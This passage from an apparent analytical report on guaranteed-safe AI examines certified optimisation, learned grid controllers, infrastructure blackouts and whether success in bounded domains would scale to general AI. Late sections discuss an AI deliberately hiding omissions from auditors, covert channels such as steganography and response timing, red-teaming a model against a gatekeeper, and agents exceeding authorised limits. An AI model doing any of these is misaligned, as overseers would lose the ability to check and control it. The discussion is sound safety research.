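An incorrect model can still give a correct answer. Suppose the generator at B can produce at most 50 MW and the AI leaves this limit out of the model. With 100 MW of demand, B produces only 40 MW, so the answer is still £3,200 and the AI passes the test. When demand reaches 115 MW, the same model will assign 55 MW to B, which is more than it can produce.

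Benchmark problems also come with a written description, whereas HASH found that supply-chain experts often don't write down the reasons for their decisions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AI could ask experts for missing knowledge, but say that language models can't yet tell when they need to ask.

AI does better at rewriting a model that people already trust, because a program can check the result. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that requires every solution of either the original or the rewritten model to have a counterpart in the other that costs no more. If an AI left the line limit out of the dispatch problem, the rewritten model could take all 100 MW from A for £2,000. The original model has no solution that cheap, so no valid certificate could exist for the rewrite.

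Bai and colleagues certified one AI-written reformulation for each of the 240 problems in a standard collection. The median check took 0.3 seconds, and the checker rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates in a separate test. Half of the new models had at least 25% fewer nonzero coefficients than the originals, though smaller models are not always faster to solve. The problems and their reformulations were selected before the team prepared the certificates, so certifying all 240 doesn't show how often the AI's first attempt was correct.

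### Learned approximations with a check

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) note in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* that neural networks trained to imitate a solver can produce solutions to large problems that average less than 1% above the lowest cost, yet do orders of magnitude worse on some ordinary inputs.

They therefore train one network to propose a dispatch and another to propose the prices that bound its cost. Suppose the first proposes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B. If the second proposes £49.50 and £29.50, the prices prove that no dispatch can cost less than £3,180, so the proposed one is at most 0.6% too expensive. If it proposes £45 and £25, the prices prove only that the dispatch is at most about 6% too expensive. If the system's limit were 2%, it would then call a conventional solver, even though the dispatch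 was already the cheapest.

On large transmission networks, this combination was over 1,000 times as fast as a conventional solver running in parallel, with a guaranteed gap of at most 2%. That speed may matter little to an operator who runs one dispatch every five minutes, but a lot to one who wants to test thousands of possible situations.

The proposed dispatch also has to respect the limits. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes repair layers, which adjust a network's output until supply matches demand. For example, if a network outputs 57 MW for A and 38 MW for B, the total is 5 MW short. A has 3 MW of spare capacity and B has 12 MW, so the repair could use a third of each, raising A to 58 MW and B to 42 MW. This meets the demand but costs £3,260, about 2% more than necessary.

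The full alternating-current equations are harder. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares two designs on 5,000 test cases. One predicts voltages and is at least 6,780 times as fast as a conventional solver, but leaves small imbalances between supply and demand. The other predicts power and then calculates the flows, which removes the imbalances but makes it only 40 to 140 times as fast as the solver. Both designs still violate some operating limits slightly.

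*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) also reports a 40-fold speedup, with costs within 1% of the optimum and an average constraint violation of about 0.0001. This small average is encouraging, but it doesn't limit the worst violation, whereas the verified networks described earlier do.

### Finding better algorithms

AI can also improve the method that finds the answer. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program. The system scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones.

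Google used it to improve how its data centres assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processor is idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. The new rule gives each machine a score for each job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. A machine where the job would use half of each scores −3. A machine where it would use 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25, so the rule ranks the first machine higher.

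The new rule beat the baseline, Google's existing rule, in a simulator on recent data that the search had not used, so Google introduced it in all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025). These are the company's own figures, but they come from real operations and a serious baseline.

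Google's scheduling software first lists the machines that can run a job, and the AI-written rule only ranks them. A bad ranking could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it. This safeguard needed no new proof. Nobody proved that the rule was the best possible, but Google didn't need such a proof to benefit from it.

Other gains are harder to assess. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped a neural network find feasible solutions to 88% of alternating-current dispatch problems, up from 14%. The other 12% or so would still need another method. The same page reports a 10.4% improvement in routing at the logistics company FM Logistic, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year, roughly what one or two long-distance lorries cover.

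Researchers are also using language models to improve solvers. In *Agentic MIP Research* (2026), AI agents wrote additions to the solver SCIP that let it solve five more problems from a standard collection. *LLM4Branch* (2026) uses language models to find rules for choosing which case to split next, and reports the best results among methods that run on ordinary processors. Certificates let engineers try AI-written code without trusting it, because the proof will fail the check if the code makes the solver skip a case.

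### Searching for proofs about controllers

The sceptic's argument is weakest for learned controllers. A solver can prove that one dispatch is the cheapest, but that doesn't prove a neural network will keep a grid stable for the next hour. Proving stability takes something like a Lyapunov function, which may be impossible to find by hand for a complicated controller. Ammann wants AI to search for one instead.

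The search for certifiable controllers is getting faster. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains a controller and its Lyapunov function together. The region from which the controller provably recovers had between 5 and 150,000 times the volume that earlier methods achieved. Volume grows quickly with width when a system has many variables, so with six variables the larger figure would mean a region about seven times as wide in each direction. Verification was up to 10,000 times as fast as with dReal, a general-purpose program for proving statements about nonlinear equations.

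In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), a specialised verifier succeeded in every reported trial on an upright pendulum, while dReal failed to finish within an hour in two of four. A failed search is safe because it only leaves the controller without a certificate, but it can make the method useless in practice.

The systems are still small. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) verifies a controller that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball in the air, a system with three variables, while a grid has thousands. Designers can sometimes avoid the search by restricting the controller. Cui, Jiang and Zhang did this for grid frequency, where one hand-written proof covered every neural network of the right form.

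The verified system may also differ from the real one. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses a controller for a simplified drone but replaces the drone's equations with a neural network trained to approximate them, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. A proof about the approximation applies to the drone only if someone also bounds the approximation's error.

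### Errors that a valid proof can contain

The dispatch example shows which mistakes a checker can find.

| Mistake | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| The AI sends 65 MW along the line | Comparing the plan with the 60 MW limit |
| The AI claims that a £3,400 dispatch is the cheapest | Asking for prices that prove it, which don't exist |
| The AI rewrites the model and drops the line limit | Comparing the new model with the original, as RPX does |
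| The original model never included the line limit | An engineer who knows the line, or an overload |
| The line can carry only 55 MW on a hot day | A monitor, if it measures the line's temperature |

In the last two cases, every calculation can be right and the proof valid. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns of a simpler version of the problem, in which a programming error puts the wrong equations in the certificate file, so the checker confirms a correct answer to a different problem from the one intended.

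AI could make such mistakes more common by producing models faster than people can read them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is also funding tools to help people audit those. For example, an auditor might ask for the cheapest dispatch at several levels of demand, see B's output reach 55 MW, and notice that the 50 MW limit is missing.

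### Which domains have the most to gain

Supply chains and drug manufacturing would probably benefit most from AI-written models, because each company or product may need its own model. Missing knowledge is also likely to cause the most trouble in these domains. A planner would have to check each model, but that may take much less time than writing it.

Grid operators could benefit more from speed when checking pairs of failures. The earlier grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs, and checking them all at one second each would take almost six days. A method 1,000 times as fast would take about eight minutes, so operators could check every pair instead of guessing which ones matter. But Klamkin and his co-authors measured the speedup for dispatch, and a neural network trained on an intact grid may do badly when two lines are missing.

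Proof search matters most where a controller has to act faster than a solver or a person can, as in frequency control and some chemical processes. Existing solvers can often handle problems such as a single day's dispatch or a small delivery round well, so proof search matters least there.

### What a fair comparison would require

A new method should be compared with the one the operator already uses, after experts have had the same time and computing power to improve the existing method. *Nominate-then-Adjudicate* (2026) uses a language model to choose solver settings. On one problem, it reached an answer within 15% of the optimum 3.09 times as fast as SCIP's default settings. But the researchers chose the 15% target after seeing the results, and the default settings were faster at reaching 10% and 5%. The timings also excluded the language model's running time. The 3.09 figure alone is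 therefore misleading, though the paper discloses all of this.

Operators should therefore choose the targets in advance and count the time spent on training, AI calls, repairs, certificates and any fallback to the old solver. They should report the worst result as well as the average, and use data from after the AI's training. For AI-written models, they would also need to count the hours experts spend correcting the models.

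An operator could separate the value of AI from the value of the guarantee by testing its current method and the AI, each with and without a certificate. Suppose a network costs £100 million a year to run with the current method, £97 million with unchecked AI and £98 million with AI that has to pass a check. The AI saves £3 million, and the check reduces that saving by £1 million. The guarantee is worth having if it prevents more than £1 million of damage a year, or if the operator would otherwise refuse to use the AI. If the current method can get the same certificate and still costs £100 million, the £2 million saving comes from AI, but if tuning brings its certified cost down to £98 million, the operator doesn't need the AI.

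## Infrastructure failures as tests of model-based guarantees

Official investigations into large failures usually establish what the operators expected and what happened. They can therefore help us assess whether a failure would still have happened if a guaranteed-safe AI controller, proved safe against the operators' own model, had been in charge. No such controller was running in any of the five cases below, so the answers are judgements.

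### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the blackout was Europe's worst in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage tends to rise when generators and other equipment absorb too little reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. Such a plant that absorbs 10 units while producing 100 MW absorbs only 5 at 50 MW and none after it disconnects. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage higher, which could disconnect another plant.

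Half an hour earlier, operators had been responding to oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. They connected more lines and reduced exports. This damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Because the oscillations were causing low voltage, they had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest on manually.

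At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more over the next two seconds. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected too.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, describes the events of the blackout as far beyond the N-1 rule. Every day it calculates which power stations must run to control the voltage, and it acknowledges always assuming that they will all obey the regulations. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, according to the panel, several large generators reached the required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. Some plants also disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The blackout could still have happened even with a valid proof based on Red Eléctrica's assumption.

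But verification might have exposed a problem in the rules themselves. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while some plants were only required to stay connected up to that voltage. Nobody could have proved that those plants would stay connected if the voltage rose even slightly above the limit. The 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe would have left a margin of 15 kV.

Verification might also have caught a gap in the plan. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that one of two generators chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. A gatekeeper that rechecked the plan after every change could have required a replacement. The utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and their trade association blames Red Eléctrica for the blackout, according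 to the Energy Institute. Red Eléctrica blames the power plants.

### The British power cut of August 2019

The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, describes how a lightning strike led to a power cut for 1.15 million customers. The strike hit a transmission line at 16:52:33, and automatic equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. This was routine, but generators then started to disconnect.

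| When | What the grid lost | Total lost |
|---|---|---|
| Within about a second | 737 MW from the Hornsea 1 wind farm, 244 MW from Little Barford power station and about 150 MW from small generators | About 1,130 MW |
| Soon afterwards | 350–430 MW from small generators that reacted to the fast fall in frequency | About 1,500 MW |
| Over the next minute or so | 210 MW more from Little Barford, about 200 MW net from other sources, and an unexplained change equivalent to 100 MW | At least 1,990 MW |

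Many of the small generators were set to disconnect if the frequency fell by more than 0.125 Hz a second. By the swing equation, the frequency of a grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy falls at exactly that rate when the grid loses 1,000 MW. A loss of 1,130 MW raises the rate to about 0.14 Hz a second, so the generators with this setting disconnect and make the shortage worse.

The system operator held reserve to cover a loss of 1,000 MW. A certificate that the grid could survive any loss up to that size would not have covered the actual loss, which was larger. It is doubtful that the reserve could have covered even 1,000 MW, because providers that were supposed to respond within 10 seconds delivered 17% less than they should have.

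Ofgem also found that, even without the lightning, a fault on one pair of lines near Hull could have disconnected three large generators and enough small ones to bring the loss to at least 1,600 MW. The operator's standard required it to prepare for faults on such pairs of lines, but the operator didn't think it had to count the small generators, and usually counted them only in bad weather or when doing so seemed economic. A verifier using the operator's usual model would have approved that afternoon's plan, but would have rejected it if the model had included the small generators.

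### Texas in February 2021

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, prepared a worst-case scenario for the winter of 2020–21 with demand of about 67,000 MW and about 14,000 MW of generation out of service. In mid-February, a severe freeze would have pushed demand to nearly 77,000 MW if ERCOT had not ordered power cuts. A joint inquiry by the US energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and over 200 died.

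Much of Texas's electricity comes from gas, and the gas supply was failing too. Wells and processing plants froze, and some lost electricity because they were not on the list of customers protected from power cuts. Cutting their power reduced the supply of fuel to power stations. Of the generator outages caused by freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit, when it should have kept running.

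A proof about how to dispatch the power stations could not have supplied the missing electricity, but a weaker guarantee that the grid would not collapse completely would still have been very valuable. ERCOT narrowly avoided a collapse by cutting off customers. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for over four minutes (the US standard is 60 Hz), and after nine minutes below that level, more generators could have disconnected automatically. A verified plan for the cuts might have kept the gas plants running, but only if the modellers had included the gas system.

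### The Rogers outage of July 2022

On 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers removed a filter from some of its routers during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. The routers then sent the core of the network far more routing information than it could handle, and the core crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, some of them for about a day.

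Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the outage for the Canadian regulator, found that Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk. An algorithm then lowered the rating because the earlier phases had gone well. The engineers' management network depended on the core that had crashed, so they struggled to reach the equipment and find the cause.

This is the case where a proof would most likely have helped. With a tool like Batfish, Rogers could have required every change to keep the number of routes sent to each core router below a fixed limit, and removing the filter would have failed that check. But the model would have needed to include the limit, because a proof that packets go only where they should would not have shown that a router was about to run out of capacity.

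### The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a computer at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included two places with the same code, DVL: Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The program mixed up the two places when working out which part of the route crossed British airspace. It could not find a sensible answer, so it shut itself down to avoid giving controllers wrong information. The backup computer ran the same software and received the same plan, and both computers had shut down within 20 seconds.

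Staff could process only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, so NATS had to restrict flights. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

A proof could easily have missed this failure. If the specification required only that the program never pass on a doubtful route, the program satisfied it by shutting down, just as the water tank's controller could avoid an overflow by never running the pump. A better specification would also require the program to set aside any plan it can't process and carry on with the next. A verifier could then have searched every permitted plan and found one with a repeated code, unless the modellers had assumed that codes were unique.

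### Causes and verdicts

The causes fall into five kinds, and most of the failures involved more than one.

| Failure | Causes | Would a proof against the operators' model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Iberia, 2025 | Equipment behaved differently from its model; several losses exceeded the planning rule | Probably not, though rechecking the plan might have helped |
| Britain, 2019 | Several losses exceeded the planning rule; equipment behaved differently from its model | No |
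| Texas, 2021 | The grid depended on a gas system outside the model; equipment behaved differently from its model; losses exceeded the planning scenario | No |
| Rogers, 2022 | A faulty change to the configuration and its risk-rating software; repairs depended on the network that had failed | Probably, if the model included router capacity |
| NATS, 2023 | A software defect; an input nobody expected | Only if the specification required the program to keep running and the model allowed repeated codes |

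Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can point out that several of these failures involved broken rules. Spanish plants disconnected too early, Hornsea 1 failed to stay connected after a fault, and some British generators may have kept settings that the rules had required them to change years before. A program could check each plant's settings against the rules in a fraction of a second, with little need for AI or an advanced proof. Getting the settings is harder. Ofgem received information that manufacturers may have built some into equipment without the knowledge of the generators' owners or the local network companies.

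The sceptics can reply that the operators' assumptions were wrong in Britain and Texas, and largely in Spain, so correct reasoning from those assumptions would not have been enough. These three cases support the sceptics' general argument about the physical world. The two failures that verification had a better chance of preventing were in computer systems, which fits ARIA's decision to begin with software.

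A specification can also set the wrong threshold. An extract from the Iberian report in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. The official incident scale counts this as a violation only after 30 seconds. By that measure, Spain had no high-voltage violation before the blackout, although high voltage caused it.

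### Preparing for a wider range of events

Engineers could make the guarantee cover more by allowing for larger losses and less reliable equipment. This would have helped in Britain, where the operator would have needed about twice as much reserve to cover the loss of 1,990 MW. Reserve and frequency response cost £132 million in 2018–19, so doubling them might cost about another £132 million a year.

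The power cut affected 892 MW of demand for at most 45 minutes, or no more than 669 megawatt-hours. At £17,000 per megawatt-hour, a value British planners have often used for lost supply, the damage was about £11 million. The extra reserve would be worth buying only if it prevented about 12 such power cuts a year. This estimate excludes the hundreds of cancelled trains, but Ofgem notes that the trains would have coped if they had restarted automatically. A software update to allow that was much cheaper than the extra reserve.

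Spain could have assumed that some power stations would fail to control voltage properly. If a plan needs nine stations to control voltage, and each does so 75% of the time, independently of the others, operators would have to run 18 to be 99% sure that at least nine were working. Running twice as many gas or hydroelectric stations would be expensive, particularly on a sunny day when solar power is cheap, and better enforcement of the rules might be cheaper.

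In Texas, a wider range would have required insulating power stations and gas wells or building spare capacity. A more cautious dispatch program could not have replaced either measure.

### Checking the model while the system runs

In Spain, the most important assumption was that plants and other users would stay connected while the grid's voltage was within its limits, so a useful monitor would have had to test that assumption directly.

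It would have had some warning. Between 11:04 and 11:09 on the morning of 28 April 2025, the voltage rose by about 30 kV in some places, and railway transformers at two substations disconnected although the grid's voltage was within its permitted range. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes this as a possible prelude to what happened later.

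A warning is useful only if the operator has time to act on it:

time to detect the problem + time to start the fallback < time until the failure

Shortly before the blackout, Red Eléctrica asked a gas power station in the south to start up and help control the voltage. The station needed 90 minutes. If a monitor had raised the alarm at 11:09 and the operator had told the station to start immediately, it would have been ready at 12:39, six minutes too late. Hydroelectric stations can start much faster. EPRI points out that many had been running earlier that morning, and that the public reports do not explain why operators didn't restart them.

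Britain's grid operator might have had a shorter warning. Ørsted, which runs Hornsea 1, later found that the wind farm's voltage control had become unstable about ten minutes before the lightning strike. A monitor with access to that data could have prompted the operator to reduce the wind farm's output or hold more reserve. Earlier simulations had suggested problems only at the wind farm's full output of 1,200 MW, but it failed while producing 799 MW.

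The main drawbacks of monitoring are that it requires sensors and data sharing and raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 100 quantities every five minutes, and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. It makes 28,800 checks a day and raises about 29 false alarms, so operators may start ignoring it. Stricter alarm thresholds would reduce the number of false alarms, but the monitor might then miss a real problem.

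Monitoring would have done little for NATS, whose program had processed more than 15 million flight plans without any sign of a problem before one stopped it. At Rogers, a monitor would have had only minutes to react. It could still have helped if engineers had changed a few routers first and the system had automatically restored the filter when the load on the core began to rise.

### Fallbacks that fail for the same reason

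In 2019, Britain's electricity system automatically cut off some customers as a last resort when the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz. This worked, and the frequency returned to 50 Hz within five minutes of the lightning strike. Local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW. Ofgem concludes that about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time, some of it probably because it was connected to the same local lines as the disconnected customers.

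Spain and Portugal had similar schemes, which operated as designed but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had built them to handle a shortage of power, which lowers the frequency. Cutting off customers can make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

The NATS backup and the Rogers management network each depended on something that had already failed. A fallback controller for an AI system would need to avoid sharing assumptions, software or communications with the main one. This can be expensive. After its outage, Rogers said it would spend at least C$250 million separating its wireless network from its wired one, but NATS might have needed only a program that set the faulty plan aside for a person to examine.

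### Learning from incidents

Operators can also correct their models after each failure. Ofgem criticised the British operator for using only eight events from 2016–17 to estimate how demand contributes to the grid's stability. A model based on more events and updated continuously would have been better, although Ofgem did not claim this would have prevented the power cut.

Updating a model requires good records, which cost money and are often missing. In 2019 most of Britain's local network companies recorded generation only every half hour, so Ofgem could not establish exactly which small generators had disconnected or why. In Spain, EPRI found that many of the devices that disconnected early in the blackout had no high-resolution measurements. Engineers also have to repeat the proofs when the model changes, and the corrected model may have no valid certificate even if the old one did.

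Investigators' recommendations also have to be carried out. After a freeze in Texas in 2011, US regulators recommended better protection against cold, but most of it was still voluntary ten years later. The Iberian panel found that the causes of the 2025 blackout closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. An updated model would at least have let planners see the danger, but someone would still have had to pay for new reactors or better-insulated gas wells.

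### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Famous failures are a selected sample. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a blackout and very little about cases where the model was right, or where it was wrong but the system had enough margin to cope. Suppose a grid has 1,000 faults in a year, its model is wrong about 20 of them, and one of those 20 causes a blackout. Anyone who reads only the blackout report will see a model that failed in the only case they examined, although it was wrong about just 2% of the faults.

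It can also be hard to tell from the reports how often models fail. On 22 April 2025, six days before the Iberian blackout, voltage in south-west Spain rose around 20 kV in less than two minutes and some large grid users disconnected. EPRI says nobody had published a comprehensive report on this event. To find out how often an assumption fails, operators would have to record small events like this one as carefully as blackouts, along with all the faults that caused no trouble.

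## What success in bounded domains would show about general AI

Dalrymple's original thesis claimed that if all three technical areas succeeded, the programme would have found "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". A grid or a factory is very different from such AI, so how strongly a success would support this claim depends on the kind of success and how hard the test was. Critics would take a real success seriously. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, wrote in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet.

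### Three grades of success

The lowest grade of success is a verified controller that beats the baseline in simulation. Dalrymple set this goal for the machine-learning area. The controller had to have provable limits on risk, outperform uncertified baselines and handle adverse events better. Cui, Jiang and Zhang came close with their frequency controllers, although they proved only that the frequency recovers, not that it stays within its limits. None of ARIA's pilots appears to have published such a result.

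A simulation can't test the world model if the simulator is built on the same assumptions. If engineers assume that a water tank's pump adds at most 5 litres a minute, and use that figure in both the proof and the simulator, the tank won't overflow in a million simulated days, but the real pump may deliver 6 litres a minute. A simulator that another team built from its own measurements would be a better test.

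The middle grade, Dalrymple's goal for the applications track, requires an operator to rely on the system for a sustained period. A sensible minimum would be a year in which staff no longer check each decision, because a grid controller would then be tested on both winter demand and summer solar output.

Even a year of operation is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a certificate limits dangerous failures to one in 100 years. To confirm this with 95% confidence from operation alone, engineers would need about 300 years without a failure, or one such year at each of 300 independent sites. One site would provide better evidence about everyday problems, such as how often readings leave the modelled range, how often the backup takes over and how long staff spend correcting the model.

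Google and JSR let learned controllers run their equipment without a published proof, so a long deployment supports the case for certificates only if a certificate changed somebody's decision. For example, a regulator might accept a certificate in place of some tests, or an operator might let the AI use a wider range of settings.

The strongest evidence would be the same tools working in a second domain with less labour. Ammann accepts that each certified system may be narrow, but argues that the workflow could still be general if it can produce many such systems. Labour on the tools and on the models needs to be counted separately. Suppose the first domain takes 20 person-years, 12 for the tools and 8 for the model, and the second takes 9, all for the model. The total has fallen by more than half, but modelling took no less labour than before. The second domain should also be different in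 kind, since moving from the British grid to the French one would be much weaker evidence than moving from a grid to a drug factory.

The table shows how far each result would support four more general claims.

| Claim | Beats the baseline in simulation | An operator relies on it for a year | Works in a second domain at lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can use the modelling tools | They can write one model | They can also keep it up to date | Experts in another field can use them too |
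| Checkable certificates work at scale | Only at the scale of the simulation | They work for a real system, fast enough to be useful | They work for more than one kind of problem |
| AI can help with formal work | Yes, if the team records what the AI did | AI can also help repair proofs when the model changes | The help isn't specific to one field |
| Institutions accept such evidence | No support | One operator does, and perhaps its regulator | Others do, if they put the second system to use |

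Evidence of how well AI helps in bounded domains may not carry over to more capable AI. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that the programme's benefit from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, and she leaves open whether they will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof-checker can't detect that the AI has left a dangerous effect out of the world model, which is partly why Ammann opposes fully automating world modelling. Auditors who can find honest mistakes in a grid model might still miss an omission that a more capable AI had hidden on purpose.

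### Open-ended tasks and human reactions

A certified grid controller would not show that engineers can specify open-ended tasks. In "Guaranteed Safe AI?", an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, host Nathan Labenz asked about agents whose only instruction is to make money or to improve scientific theories. The second kind is especially difficult because the agent's job is to correct the world model meant for checking its actions.

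Labenz also brought up a famous move by a Go-playing AI that no human expert would have chosen. Ammann replied that a model of the Go board leaves room for surprising and creative moves. That is true of Go, whose rules stay the same, but a scientist's best idea may show that the accepted rules are wrong.

Success with a grid would also provide little evidence about whether we can model human reactions. A grid controller can treat people as a range of demand, because the choices of a million households roughly average out, so it never has to predict how one person will respond to a message. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it.

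Ammann's essay offers a partial answer in a passage about steganography, the hiding of a message inside something that looks innocent. She would require a proof that the AI's solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no choice. This leaves almost no room for hidden instructions or manipulation. If that is too strict, engineers could allow several solutions but limit how much information the choice between them can carry.

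Another commenter took this to mean that people are safe from any message below a certain number of bits. But nobody knows the number, and the AI could leak more information by varying how long it takes to answer.

The limit suits some tools much better than others. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, an AI that picks one can convey up to 10 bits. A chatbot that writes 500 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can convey up to about 5,000 bits. A scheduler could work well under a 10-bit limit, but a chatbot could write only about one word.

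### Set-points and internet access

Suppose a controller's only output is a target temperature for a reactor, which it sends once a minute. If the target must be between 60 and 80°C in steps of 0.1 degrees, the controller has 201 possible commands. A gatekeeper can check every one against the model. As long as the software is secure, the controller has no other way to affect the reactor.

A general agent with internet access can send emails, buy things, run programs and give instructions to other agents. The effects depend on people and computers that nobody has modelled. An email that is harmless when one engineer reads it could lead another to switch off a pump. Even reading a web page sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry information out. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised limits in several incidents. A proof about the modelled actions doesn't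 help if the agent finds an action that the model leaves out.

Ammann acknowledged in the podcast that even a narrow system interacts with the rest of the world, and suggested allowing for uncertainty at the edges of the model. This can work for a grid, where engineers can put an upper limit on demand. For an agent that sends emails, the model would have to allow for every possible reply and whatever the recipient might do next. A gatekeeper using such a cautious model would probably block nearly every email.

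According to Bloomfield and Rushby, systems often fail because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, including the machine and its users but not the wider organisation and society. They expect this mistake to be harder to avoid with AI, because abilities such as using natural language involve it in more of what people do. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who found previously unrecognised hazards in an AI system for monitoring prescriptions and in a face recognition system for criminal justice. A general agent's boundary would be much harder to draw than those of these two systems, which had specific jobs.

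For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby put more emphasis on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They add that resilience can't be the main defence where the harm would be irreversible.

### Why easy domains are weak evidence

ARIA's seven criteria favour domains that people can measure, predict and model. This is a sensible way to begin, but the method might succeed in such domains even if it could never work for general AI. How much this selection effect weakens the evidence depends on how likely success in these domains would be if the method could work for general AI, compared with if it could not.

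The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the method will scale to general AI. If it will, a test in a bounded domain has a 90% chance of success. If it won't, the test still has a 60% chance, because the domain is easy. After a success, the probability that the method scales is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 39%

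After a failure, it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.28), or about 10%. Success should therefore make this person only a little more hopeful, but failure should make them much less hopeful, because a method that fails in an easy domain is unlikely to work in a hard one.

The table extends the example to other tests, starting from the same 30%. It assumes that the results in different domains are independent.

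| Test | Chance of passing if the method scales | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One easy domain | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| At least one of three easy domains | 99.9% | 93.6% | 31% | Under 1% |
| All three easy domains | 72.9% | 21.6% | 59% | 13% |
| One much harder test | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |

In his thesis, Dalrymple aimed for a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. If a programme tries three easy domains and needs only one success, it will probably get one whether or not the method scales, so the success is almost no evidence that it does. Anyone judging the result needs to know how many domains the programme tried. Success in all three would be stronger evidence, but not as strong as the table suggests if shared tools or experts make the domains likely to succeed together.

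Success on a harder test would be more informative. In the podcast, Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, said he would like to put the general-purpose model Claude inside the framework and check its plans against a world model and safety specification. Researchers could give such a model many different jobs, ask a red team to help it get around the gatekeeper, and measure how much useful work it could still do. Failure would count less against the method than failure on a grid, because even a method that eventually scales might not pass such a test yet.

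### Whether bounded systems would be enough

Proponents can reply that nobody needs to verify general agents if bounded systems provide most of the benefits of advanced AI. Ammann wants to contain a powerful AI system and still get useful work out of it, rather than change its goals. Her target is AI that is too dangerous for people to use directly, perhaps because it could manipulate them or copy itself to other computers, but not capable enough to discover new physics by computation alone.

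In the podcast, Goldhaber described a similar plan. General-purpose AI would help build a narrow AI system for each field, and people would use the narrow systems after they were verified. Labenz compared this to researcher Eric Drexler's idea that an AI system can be very good at one thing without being very dangerous. Omohundro likewise argues that AI doesn't need goals of its own or the freedom to act on them. It could take a formally specified problem and return a solution with a proof.

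Under Goldhaber's "oil spot strategy", developers would start with areas that are easier to model, such as infrastructure and software, then spread outwards until the models joined up. Dalrymple also wanted models to connect across domains. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model could change when a grid model predicts people will use electricity. Ammann and Goldhaber disagreed about how far this could go. She said the framework wasn't meant to produce a verifiably safe chatbot, while he thought it just wasn't ready for that yet.

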